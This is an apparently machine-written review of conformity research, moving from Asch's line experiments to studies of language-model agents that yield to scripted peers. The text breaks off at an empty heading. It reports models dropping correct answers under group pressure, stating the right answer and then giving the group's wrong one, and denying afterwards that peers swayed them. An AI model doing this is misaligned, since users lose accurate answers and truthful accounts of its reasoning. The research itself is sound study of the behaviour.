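# Conformity, peer pressure and status hierarchies among language-model agents

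## Conformity and status in people, and four explanations for similar behaviour in models

Conformity is a change in an answer or action towards that of a group, caused by exposure to the group. A status hierarchy is a stable ranking in which some members of a group receive more deference, influence or resources than others. Psychologists have long studied both in people, and researchers have more recently looked for them in language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to read messages and then act or answer. Such agents often adopt each other's wrong answers, and groups of them sometimes settle on one view or form rankings. These outcomes resemble human behaviour but may have different causes. Most of the terms for distinguishing these causes come from research on people, as does the experiment that many studies of models adapt.

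### Asch's line-judgment experiment

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, first reported the experiment in 1951 and gave the full account in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956). A student joins several other young men in a classroom for a session presented as a test of eyesight. The others are confederates who have met the experimenter beforehand and rehearsed. They sit in two rows and leave the student the last seat but one, so that he hears nearly everyone else answer before his turn. The experimenter sets up two cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three lines numbered 1 to 3, one of which is as long as the single line. Each man calls out the number of the matching line, in the order of the seats.

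There are 18 such comparisons. On the six neutral trials, the confederates answer correctly, and the session opens with two of these to make the group credible. On the 12 critical trials, they all name the same wrong line. Their errors are large, between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. Asch told the confederates to speak clearly and firmly, but not to argue with the student, look straight at him or act surprised. The experimenter records each answer without comment and interviews the student afterwards.

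The 123 students whom Asch tested this way gave wrong answers on 36.8 percent of the critical trials. Among 37 students who judged the same lines alone and in writing, the figure was 0.7 percent. Individual students in the tested group varied widely. Of the 123, 24 percent never yielded, a little over a quarter answered wrongly on eight or more of the 12 critical trials, and six men did so on all 12. Slightly different figures circulate because Asch published several reports. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), an Asch-style study of language models, cites about 32 percent from his 1951 report.

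Asch then varied the number of opponents and tested the effect of an ally. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that students erred on 3.6 percent of critical trials against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, and that further opponents added little. One ally who answered correctly removed most of the effect. According to Soffer and colleagues, errors in Asch's 1951 report fell from about 32 to 5.5 percent. In the 1955 article, where allies were either instructed confederates or other unsuspecting students, errors fell to a quarter of their usual frequency.

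Errors fell to 9 percent when one confederate dissented, even though he always chose a line further from the truth than the majority's. His answers could not have been evidence for the right line, but they broke the group's unanimity. This made disagreement less lonely and the majority seem less reliable, so the result fits more than one account of why people yield.

Asch also had 14 students listen to the confederates' answers but write down their own instead of announcing them. These students erred on 12.5 percent of critical trials, about a third of the usual rate. Asch did not regard this as full privacy, since all but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers.

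In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) pooled 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's line task and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Conformity tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people give their group's goals more weight relative to their own, than in individualist ones.

The effect persists in recent work. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and found errors on 33 percent of critical trials, or 25 percent when they paid for correct answers. The drop suggests that some unpaid participants knew the right line but gave a wrong answer anyway, though the money may also have made people look more carefully.

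### Why people yield

When Asch interviewed them, some of the men who yielded most said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. Some took their disagreement with the group as a sign of a general defect in themselves, which they felt they had to hide.

These reasons roughly match two kinds of social influence that Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in 1955 in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They objected that earlier researchers had used the word "group" for many different kinds of influence. Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say as evidence about what is true. Under normative influence, a person yields to what others expect, to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. The two usually occur together, but either can occur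 alone. Someone may repeat a view he disbelieves to please his friends, or believe an opponent he has no wish to please.

Deutsch and Gerard argue that both informational and normative influence were at work in Asch's classroom. They remark that a participant with his eyes shut might safely stake his life on the others' unanimous judgment, but with his eyes open he also trusts what he sees. He also sits among acquaintances who might ridicule him.

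They isolated the normative part by keeping the confederates' answers the same and changing the social setting. Students at New York University judged two series of lines, and on 24 critical trials three other people appeared to give wrong answers. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the majority. Those who sat in booths, where they pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel, made 5.92. Other students sat in the same booths, but the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors. These students made an average of 12.47 errors.

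A sense of obligation to the group may explain that last figure, even though the prize was for accuracy and every error counted against the group. Seven of the 15 students mentioned such an obligation without prompting, and nobody in the booths without a prize did. The lights had shown both sets of students the same answers, so a difference in evidence does not easily explain why errors doubled. The comparison between the booths and the open room is harder to interpret, because some students had not understood that their answers in the booths were anonymous. Commitment strongly reduced errors. Students who wrote down their own answer before seeing the others' averaged between one and three errors.

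An essay on the website Read the Sequences argues that neither influence is enough on its own to explain the results of experiments like Asch's. People conform less when the group cannot see their answer, which is hard to explain if they are only weighing evidence. They also conform less when the majority is blatantly wrong, which is hard to explain if they only want to avoid standing out. Asch found this second effect in one variation, where errors fell from 56.7 percent when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch to 25.7 percent when they differed by three quarters.

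People who yield to a group may or may not keep its view once the group has gone. In 1958, the psychologist Herbert Kelman used "compliance" for yielding to gain a reward or avoid a punishment, which lasts only while the influential party is watching. He used "internalization" for adopting a view because it fits one's own values. He placed "identification", adopting a view to keep up a relationship with someone, between the two. Psychologists now often contrast public compliance, stating the group's view without holding it, with private acceptance, coming to hold it. Normative influence tends to go with compliance and informational influence with acceptance. Bond and Smith find a good deal of support for the view that yielding in Asch's task is mostly compliance, although the men who decided that their eyes were at fault do not fit this view.

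Many psychologists see a more general motive behind normative influence. Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued in *The Need to Belong* (1995) that people have a fundamental need to form and keep at least a few lasting, positive relationships. They expected this need to appear in many kinds of situation, direct people's attention and effort towards meeting it, and harm them when it goes unmet. Conformity also depends on which group is judging. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues in which conformity to an obviously wrong answer rose from 32 to 58 percent when the majority belonged to the participants' in-group, meaning people who share a group label with them, and fell to 8 percent when it belonged to an out-group.

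Status is a person's standing in the eyes of a group. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) distinguished dominance, which is rank held through force or the threat of it, from prestige, which is rank that others freely grant to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. Henrich and Gil-White argued that learners defer to skilled people in return for the chance to watch and copy them. Deference to prestige therefore resembles informational influence, while someone who gives way to a bully may comply without privately agreeing.

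### What reaches a language-model agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is; it writes by adding one piece after another. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop or a dialogue, where it reads messages, may use tools such as a web search, and acts or answers. Its prompt is the text it receives before it writes. When another agent answers a question, the surrounding software copies that answer into the prompt, alongside the instructions and the question. The model has no other access to its peers, so it receives no facial cues such as the raised eyebrows that Deutsch and Gerard thought so effective when people sat in the same room.

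Experimenters create the social setting by describing it to the model in text. In one prompt from *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tell a model that its name is agent_00, that it is in a meeting with 19 other people, and that everyone will see its vote. They also tell it that it privately prefers an apple to a banana as decoration for the room, and that two people it asked both said banana. No meeting takes place, and the two people are scripted peers, supposed fellow participants whose messages the experimenter wrote, as Asch wrote the lines of his confederates. Soffer and colleagues place a model in "Group Blue" by adding one sentence to its standing instructions. Experimenters can also give a model a rank in its prompt, which is called assigned rank, or rank can emerge from interaction among agents that began as equals.

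Asch had proposed something similar for people. He suggested telling a subject how a group had judged the lines, without the group present, to see what effect knowing about the disagreement has on its own.

Experimenters can ask the same model a question with and without the peers' answers. They then compute a conformity rate, the share of trials in which the agent gives the group's answer instead of the one it gave or would give alone. Private acceptance is harder to measure. Experimenters can test it in a person by asking again after the group has left the room. If they delete the peers' answers from a model's prompt, an ordinary model retains nothing of them and gives the answer it would give alone, whether or not it conformed before. If they leave the answers in the prompt, the model is still under the group's influence.

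### Four explanations for a model that yields

Suppose an agent answers a question correctly when alone, but gives a wrong answer after reading that seven peers chose it. This change has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may hold for the same model.

The agent may have a social motive, meaning a lasting disposition to seek acceptance, approval or rank that guides its behaviour across situations. In people, the need to belong would be an example. In models, such a motive could come from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers shape it into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. A disposition to please users could extend to peers. If the agent has a social motive, yielding should depend on what it stands to gain or lose socially. It should yield less when it learns that nobody will see its answer, even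 if its peers' answers stay the same, and this should hold in both familiar and unfamiliar settings.

An agent that adopts its peers' answer may instead be inferring that the answer is correct, as people do under informational influence. For example, a question might have three options, with each peer choosing the right one 60 percent of the time and each wrong one 20 percent of the time. A peer is then three times as likely to name an option when it is right as when it is wrong, so each independent peer who names it triples its odds against either alternative, and three peers multiply them by 27. If the agent initially put 90 percent on its own answer and 5 percent on theirs, the odds were 18 to 1 in favour of its own. After it hears the three peers, the odds are 27 to 18 in favour of theirs, so it should switch. If two of the peers had merely copied the third, their agreement would count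 only once and the agent should keep its answer. If this explanation is right, agents will yield more when they are less certain and when their peers are more reliable and independent, and an audience will make no difference.

A social script is a pattern of how people behave in a kind of situation, which a model learns from text and reproduces when it recognises the situation. In novels, minutes and forum threads, people often give way in meetings or side with their friends, and a model may continue a meeting in the same way. It may also recognise Asch's famous experiment. According to the magazine The Psychologist, textbook coverage of the study has become increasingly biased, although 63.2 percent of the answers went against the majority. A model that learned the story from such retellings might yield because the subject in the story does. Another model might recognise the experiment and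 answer as someone who has read the textbook would. In either case, the model's behaviour should change if an experimenter keeps the structure of the situation but alters the task, names and setting so that it no longer resembles well-known stories. Behaviour that comes from a motive should stay the same, though it is unclear whether a sufficiently general script would itself amount to a motive.

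Another possible explanation is copying, which doesn't require peers. A model can become more likely to produce text that has already occurred several times in its prompt, whether that text is an answer, a date or a typing error. Seven lines that end in the letter B may raise the chance of an eighth B for that reason alone. If copying explains the effect, seven Bs in a column of meaningless entries, with no participants attached, should shift the model's answer about as far as seven peers who answer B.

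## Experiments with scripted peers: how often models yield

Most experiments on conformity in language models adapt Asch's procedure. Experimenters ask a model a question by itself, then ask it again with the answers of several scripted peers in the prompt. These answers are usually unanimous and wrong. A peer may be just a line such as "Participant 1: I choose B". Because the experimenters write these lines, they can change the number of peers, how sure the peers sound or how much they agree without changing the rest of the prompt.

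### The design and the conformity rate

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, use a simple version of the design. They tell a model that it is one of the participants in an experiment, show it a question and the answers of one to nine earlier participants, then ask it to answer. For questions with a right answer, they keep only those the model answers correctly alone, because an error on any other question might come from ignorance. The conformity rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the peers' answer.

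Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly by itself. When six peers name the same wrong option, it switches to that option on 20 of those 80 and to a different wrong option on 8. Its conformity rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. Some researchers count every new error as conformity, which would give 28 out of 80, or 35 percent. The choice matters in practice because Zhu and colleagues found many answers that were neither correct nor the same as the peers' answer, both on open-ended factual questions and in an object-counting task.

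Designs also differ in whether the model can see its first answer. Some experimenters leave it in the conversation, so the model has to contradict itself to yield. Others start a new conversation and compare the two answers. Deutsch and Gerard found that people seldom yield once they have written down their own answer, so rates from the two designs may not be comparable.

### How much yielding would be sensible

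A conformity rate of 30 or 60 percent means little without an estimate of how often the model should yield. The earlier calculation with three peers extends to a benchmark for any number of peers. If the agent's odds for its own answer are *O* to 1 and each independent peer multiplies the odds for the other answer by *L*, the agent should yield to *n* unanimous peers when *L*ⁿ is greater than *O*.

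Suppose a question has four options, and each peer picks the right one 70 percent of the time and each wrong one 10 percent of the time, so *L* is 7. An agent that is 90 percent sure of its answer, and divides the rest evenly among the other three options, has odds of 27 to 1 for its answer against any one of them. If three independent peers all pick the same other option, the odds become 27 to 343, and the agent should yield. If the three peers are copies of one another, they count as one peer, so the odds are 27 to 7 and the agent should keep its answer. Copies are a realistic case for language models, since several agents may run on the same model and share its mistakes.

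An agent that is 90 percent sure should yield to two independent peers. One that is 99 percent sure should yield to three, though only just (343 against 297), and one that is 99.9 percent sure should not yield until there are five.

A model that conforms often can be acting sensibly. Experimenters rarely tell the model how reliable the peers are or whether they answered independently, so in most of these experiments nobody can say what the right conformity rate would have been. Scripted peers are also wrong far more often than real ones would be. Trusting a unanimous group looks like a defect when the peers are scripted to be wrong every time, though it may be a good policy elsewhere.

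### Early results

Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, small even for 2024, and all of them sometimes adopted the peers' wrong answers. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose with the number of peers on both factual questions and questions of political opinion. When the peers gave random answers instead, the same model's accuracy hardly changed as their number grew. The errors therefore depended on the peers agreeing, not just on their presence.

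All four models also conformed more when the peers sounded confident. When the peers sounded unsure ("I guess it's Kings"), Gemma 2 and Llama 3 conformed less, as an agent that weighs evidence should, but Mistral and Qwen2 conformed more.

Zhu and colleagues also compared each model with its base version, which has learned to predict text but has not gone through post-training. The post-trained version conformed less in all four cases. The difference was clear for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but slight for Mistral and Qwen2, whose rates were low to begin with. If models yielded mainly because they learn to please in post-training, the post-trained versions should conform more. A base model simply continues a document, and a document in which six participants have said B may well continue with another B. The comparison does not rule out a social motive from post-training, because post-training may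 also make a model better at attending to the question, which could hide the motive's effect.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces a larger test called BenchForm, with 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning, and runs 11 models on it. BenchForm has five protocols. In the Raw protocol, the model answers alone. In the other four, six scripted peers answer before it. Under Correct Guidance, the peers all give the correct answer in a single round, and under Wrong Guidance they all give the same wrong answer. Under Trust, the peers answer a series of questions correctly and then give a wrong answer to the last one. Under Doubt, they answer the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were correct.

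For the three protocols meant to mislead, Weng and colleagues take the questions that the model answers correctly alone and compute the share that it then gets wrong. The largest model of each family had these rates, in percent:

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
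| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

Only the Wrong Guidance and Trust columns can measure yielding to wrong peers. Under Doubt, the peers' last answer is correct and matches the answer the model gave alone, so an error means the model moved away from the group. Weng and colleagues also call this a conformity rate, but it measures distrust of the peers.

For Llama 3 70B, the error rate was 14.7 percent when the peers had no history, 33.9 percent after one earlier round of correct answers and 44.4 percent after five. An agent that weighs evidence should defer more to peers who have been right before, since they are more likely to be right again. GPT-4o also erred more often under Trust than under Wrong Guidance, but Gemma 2 erred less often. Model size made a large difference. Under Wrong Guidance, Qwen2 7B erred on 95.3 percent of the questions it could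 answer alone, compared with 28.9 percent for Qwen2 72B.

### How many peers it takes

Asch's students yielded little more to a large group than to three opponents. Weng and colleagues kept six peers in the prompt and varied how many belonged to the majority. In the Doubt condition, Llama 3 70B's error rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 percent when the majority shrank from six to three. This means the model rejected a correct answer less often when fewer of the peers who gave it had been wrong before. It does not show that the model yields less to a smaller group of mistaken peers.

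Qwen2 72B's conformity rate, by contrast, rose from 30.0 to 39.9 percent when the majority shrank from six to five, and Weng and colleagues suggest that a single dissenter made the model conform more. They report the change under the Trust protocol, but 30.0 percent is the model's Doubt rate in their main results.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, varied the level of peer disagreement in finer steps. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash 45 yes-or-no questions about green energy, compulsory vaccination and responsible AI, such as whether it valued the moral principles behind green energy. They told the model that it had previously answered yes, or no, and that some percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. They raised this percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and repeated each case 30 times.

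The share of changed answers stayed low while few peers disagreed, rose steeply around a threshold and then levelled off near the top. On green energy, the share of disagreeing peers needed to flip half of Gemini's answers ranged from 62 to 93 percent, depending on the kind of question and on whether the assigned answer was yes or no. GPT-4o-mini, which answered a subset of the questions, had a threshold of about 40 to 50 percent.

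Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare the curve to thresholds in human conformity, but an agent that weighs evidence would also produce such a curve. With two options and independent peers who are right 60 percent of the time, each opponent multiplies the odds against the agent's answer by 1.5, and each supporter divides them by 1.5. Seven opponents and three supporters together multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. An agent that had been 83 percent sure would then be undecided, and if it answers in proportion to its confidence, its curve is S-shaped with a threshold at 70 percent opposition. The analogy to weighing evidence is loose, because most of these questions have no right answer.

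The design has two further weaknesses. It assigns the model's first answer instead of asking for it, so a low threshold may only mean that the model would have given the other answer anyway. This could explain why, on questions about values, Gemini abandoned a "no" at 63 percent disagreement but a "yes" only at 85 percent. The prompt also ends by asking for a final answer "taking into account your peers' responses", so a model that changes its answer is partly following instructions.

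Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, came closer to Asch's original task. They showed a reference line and two others, marked A and B, to 12 open-weight models that can process images, and asked which of the two matched the reference. With other images, the models had to match colours or numbers of dots. They used only images that a model judged perfectly when alone. They then added replies from other participants and read the probability of each letter directly from the model.

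Most models became more likely to give the wrong letter with each additional peer, and some eventually gave it almost every time. In a few of the larger models, the effect levelled off at three or four peers, as it does in people. The effect almost vanished when right and wrong replies were equally common.

On a question with two options, if ten independent peers who are each right 70 percent of the time all give the same answer, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of about 4,800, so even an agent that was 99.9 percent sure of the other answer should give way. An agent that treats every reply as independent would be expected to yield steadily more often as peers are added. For an agent that treats later replies as possibly copied from earlier ones, it would make sense for the rate to level off. A steady rise could also come from a model that repeats whatever is common in its prompt.

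### Difficulty and uncertainty

Models yield more on harder questions. Zhu and colleagues compared 57 subjects within a single multiple-choice test and found that Llama 3 8B conformed more in the subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777. They also measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave to its solo answer. Initial confidence was higher on questions where a model never yielded than on those where it yielded at least once.

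Bellina and colleagues varied the difficulty by making two colours more or less alike. Across ten levels of difficulty, Qwen2.5 32B conformed more as the colours became more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.97, even though it had judged every image correctly on its own. Confidence did not consistently predict conformity across the 12 models, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Bellina and colleagues used the raw score that a model computes for the correct letter before converting its scores into probabilities. The probability depends on how far that score exceeds the other letter's score, so the raw score alone is a poor guide to confidence. Difficulty may have reflected uncertainty that the raw score missed.

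In *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues tested GPT-4o in September 2024 on three tasks, which they ranked by certainty. It had to pick the circle most like a target, identify a brain tumour in a scan, and decide whether a child's drawing of a house indicated depression, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or typical development. Each task had three options, and the researchers ran ten trials in each condition. GPT-4o made no errors when it answered alone. After five peers gave wrong answers, it was right in 50 percent of trials on the circles, 40 percent on the scans and none on the drawings.

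The results for the circles and the scans differ by one trial out of ten, so only the result for the drawings stands out. Greater uncertainty may explain it, but so may the peers' expertise, which increased along with the uncertainty. The prompts of Hadar Shoval and colleagues describe the peers as participants in the circle task, doctors in the scan task and psychiatrists in the drawing task. The right answer to the drawing task also rests on a consensus of experts, so agreement among five psychiatrists is good evidence of that consensus.

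When the peers gave a mixture of right and wrong answers, GPT-4o was right in 80 percent of trials on the circles, all of them on the scans and again none on the drawings. The fall to 80 percent was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.46), and there was no fall on the scans, although the article's abstract describes every difference from the solo condition as significant. On the drawings, a divided group had the same effect as a unanimous one, so agreement among the peers cannot fully explain the effect there.

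### Whether peers mislead more than they correct

An agent that ignores its peers to avoid their errors also loses their corrections. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured how often peers mislead models and how often they correct them. They gave 2,500 questions to four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model answered alone, saw responses from six scripted peers, then answered again with its first answer still in the conversation. Harmful revision is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, and beneficial revision is the share of initially wrong answers that become right.

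When six peers all gave the same wrong answer, harmful revision rose from 15.6 to 62.9 percent, while six peers agreeing on the right answer raised beneficial revision from 32.7 to 51.5 percent. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They add that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers give no reasons that might help it solve them.

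Some of the asymmetry also comes from the starting figures, and would appear even if models followed right and wrong peers equally. Those figures come from a mixed group in which three peers give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. Replacing this group with six wrong peers removes three votes for the right answer and gives six to a single wrong one, whereas replacing it with six right peers only adds three votes to an answer that already led.

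Individual models differed widely from the averages. With unanimous peers, Qwen2.5 7B gave up 95.5 percent of its right answers and corrected 98.2 percent of its wrong ones, so it nearly always followed the group, whether the group was right or wrong. Gemma 2 9B gave up 18.4 percent and corrected 5.0 percent. Mistral 7B gave up 61.3 percent of its right answers when its peers were unanimously wrong, but it gave up 51.7 percent even with the mixed group.

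The models changed 25.3 percent of their answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure, leaving no answer to follow. Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B each changed about 44 percent. Llama changed fewer, 39.4 percent, when all six peers gave answers, split evenly between right and wrong. Counting every changed answer as conformity would therefore include changes made without any peer answer to follow.

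Qu and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Models that revised their answers after seeing unanimous peers reported slightly less confidence than models that revised after seeing the mixed group. If the models had treated the peers' answers as evidence, they should have been more confident when all six agreed. The ratings are weak evidence because the researchers do not treat them as calibrated probabilities.

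Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful revision only when all the peers were wrong. Asking the models to reconsider after their second answer made them less likely to change their answers at all, so they also corrected fewer mistakes. Weng and colleagues had found that the effect of a similar instruction to double-check depends on the model. In the Trust condition, it lowered Llama 3 70B's error rate from 44.4 to 22.8 percent but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5 to 45.0 percent.

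### Who the peers are

According to social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané set out in 1981, a group's influence depends on the number of its members, their strength (such as authority or expertise) and their immediacy (how close they are). Bellina and colleagues tested all three. When they replaced the neutral word "participants" with "scientists", "policemen" or "judges", conformity rose by about 15 percent on average. It fell when they used "kids" or "chatbots".

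Qu and colleagues found a smaller effect when they gave one of the six peers a title such as team leader or research director. The title raised the rate of harmful revision from 15.6 to 20.6 percent in the mixed group, but only from 62.9 to 65.0 percent when all six peers were wrong.

Such effects don't need a social explanation, since a scientist's judgment is better evidence than a child's on many questions. But a judge's rank is weaker evidence about whether two colours match, so rank may have some influence beyond its value as evidence.

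Bellina and colleagues labelled each reply with how far away its author was, or how long ago the author had answered. Models conformed less to distant replies than to ones from "right here" or "right now", by up to about 30 percent. The effect of physical distance is harder to explain as a response to evidence, because someone ten metres away judges the colours in a picture no better than someone ten kilometres away. The result fits a social script in which people nearby count for more, and it also fits a social motive. A simple tendency to copy does not predict it, because the replies name the same letter in both cases, although the added labels change the surrounding text.

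### Frontier models and repeated sampling

Most of the models above are small or have since been replaced by newer ones. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six current models in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single change of answer may be chance. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou therefore asked each question a hundred times without peers and a hundred times with each number of peers, always in a new conversation, and compared the distributions of answers.

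The task was to fill a blank in one of ten English sentences. Each model first filled each blank freely 100 times, and the words it used at least five times counted as its own. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied words that the tested model had never used. These were very close in meaning to the word it had used most, somewhat similar or very different. The test questions then offered two of all these words and two fillers. One, two, five or ten scripted participants all chose the word of the pair that the model had picked less often when answering alone.

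When a model chose between two of its own words, having ten participants choose one of them raised the share of trials in which the model chose that word by 49 percentage points on average. The average rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the participants chose a word the model had never used, the rise was 30 points for a close word, 24 for a somewhat similar one and zero for a very different one.

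One of the sentences describes hikers who have heard stories of a certain kind of view at the top of a mountain. When alone, GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking". It chose "spectacular" in 9 of 100 trials after one participant had chosen it, in 99 after two and in 98 after ten. It never chose "obstructed", no matter how many participants did.

Models did not always yield more to larger groups. The average rise in yielding changed by less than three points between five participants and ten, and GPT-6 Sol often yielded less to ten than to five. In one case a model moved away from the group, calling a gallery "deserted" in 43 of 100 trials when alone but in only 2 after five participants had chosen that word.

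Rajasekaran and Vasileiou liken the choice between a model's own words to informational influence, and the adoption of a word it had not used to normative influence, though they do not claim that models feel social pressure. The second comparison is doubtful because a model that accepts a close synonym has not given an answer it had reason to think wrong, and hearing that others prefer the synonym is some evidence that it fits. Normative influence in Asch's sense should show most clearly with the very different words, but the models almost never yielded to those, with a significant rise on only 3 of the 180 questions that offered one. Asch's students gave plainly wrong answers on more than a third of critical trials. However, the contrast rests on ten sentences of one type, and the prompt gave the models no reason to care what the other participants thought.

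### Why a change of answer does not reveal its cause

Experiments with scripted peers show that a model's answer depends on what its peers answer, but they cannot show why, because the peers' answers may influence it in several ways. Six lines that name option B are evidence for B, but they also indicate what the group expects, resemble a familiar kind of scene and repeat the letter B six times. Adding a seventh line strengthens all of these at once.

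Models yield more on harder questions. This is among the most consistent findings in these experiments, but it too fits all three explanations. An agent that weighs evidence should yield more when it is less sure, and one that seeks approval gives up less by yielding when it has no firm view. A tendency to copy will also have more effect when the model leans only weakly towards another answer.

A model that may answer only with a letter cannot say that it disagrees with the group, so its answer doesn't show whether it accepts the group's view or only complies in public. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases in which their answers had changed once peers were present, including Doubt cases in which they had moved away from the group. Llama 3 70B admitted the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and in 129 of these it said that it would now change its answer. Qwen2 72B admitted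 it in 7 of 260. Qwen2's denials are hard to accept, since it had answered differently when alone in all 260 cases, though chance may explain some of the changes. A model that is ready to change its answer under questioning may also be yielding to the questioner.

Some results suggest that much of the effect does not depend on peers. Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of individual answers with one sentence from an organiser saying that all the earlier participants had chosen B. The model conformed less, although it had the same information about the group. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) removed the group altogether. Models abandoned 10.3 percent of their right answers when they were only asked again, and 66.5 percent when the prompt asserted a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. Attributing the answer to experts raised the figure further in all six models. Without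 such a control, researchers using scripted peers would have counted the whole change as conformity.

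## Tests of whether models recognise the experiment or merely copy text

Language models learn from text that often describes Asch's experiment together with its result. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), for example, gives the procedure, the error rates with and without a group, and the effect of an ally.

This makes the results of a plain replication with a language model hard to interpret. A model that yields on a third of the trials may be responding to its peers, following a social script for the experiment or reproducing the published error rate. A rate of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that recognises the other participants as confederates has a good reason to ignore them. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by disguising the experiment and by removing the peers from the prompt but keeping their answer.

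### PsyAgentBench

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) presents PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. Bose, an independent researcher, released the paper as a preprint in August 2026, without peer review. In the benchmark's version of Asch's experiment, five scripted peers write the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model answers.

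Bose varies three features of the prompt. A "named" prompt tells the model it is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, while a "blind" prompt presents the same task as a routine perception exercise. The model matches either lines, as in Asch's original task, or invented strings of glyphs, a task with the same structure but little wording in common with descriptions of the original. Some prompts also open with a one-sentence persona, which is either agreeable (warm, cooperative and placing a high value on group harmony) or disagreeable (sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others).

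Three open-weight models took the test: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They had these conformity rates, in percent:

| Model | Task | Blind | Named | Named, agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lines | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Glyphs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0.0 | 0.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Glyphs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
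| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0.0 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Glyphs | 0.0 | 39.2 | 85.8 |

Each rate comes from 120 trials, so a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.1 percent. The trials repeat a few items over 20 runs, so they carry less information than 120 separate questions would. Some of the rates cannot be simple fractions of 120 trials, since 0.4 percent of 120 is about half a trial. Bose mentions a correction for errors that models make without peers, which may explain this.

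When the prompt did not name the experiment, the models almost never followed the group. They may have recognised the trick in the line task, but this is less likely to explain the result with the glyphs. Naming the experiment made no real difference to either Llama model unless the prompt also included the agreeable persona. With gpt-oss-120B, the name alone raised the conformity rate on the line task from zero to 83.3 percent. That is more than twice the rate among Asch's students, so the model was not simply reproducing the published figure. The result fits better with the model following a social script in which the subject of a conformity experiment conforms.

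When the model yielded, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. In one response it wrote that it was following the group's consensus although the correct line was 15 units long. It had evidently not misjudged the lines, so the response looks like public compliance without private acceptance. However, a model playing a conforming subject could write the same thing. Bose also cautions that such an explanation is generated text and does not reveal the mechanism behind the answer.

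The two larger models differed under the agreeable persona. With the experiment named, Llama 3.3 70B yielded on 46.2 percent of the line trials but only 3.8 percent of the glyph trials. Bose thinks recall of the specific experiment would produce this pattern. The persona's call for harmony applies equally to both tasks, so obedience to the persona cannot by itself explain the drop. Difficulty does not explain it well either, because models usually yield more on harder questions, and the Llama models made more errors on the glyphs when alone, up to 10 percent.

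With the persona, gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent when the task changed, which Bose finds consistent with a more general mechanism. But without the persona, the same change cut the rate from 83.3 to 39.2 percent, so familiar material seems to have mattered for this model too.

### What the name and the persona may be doing

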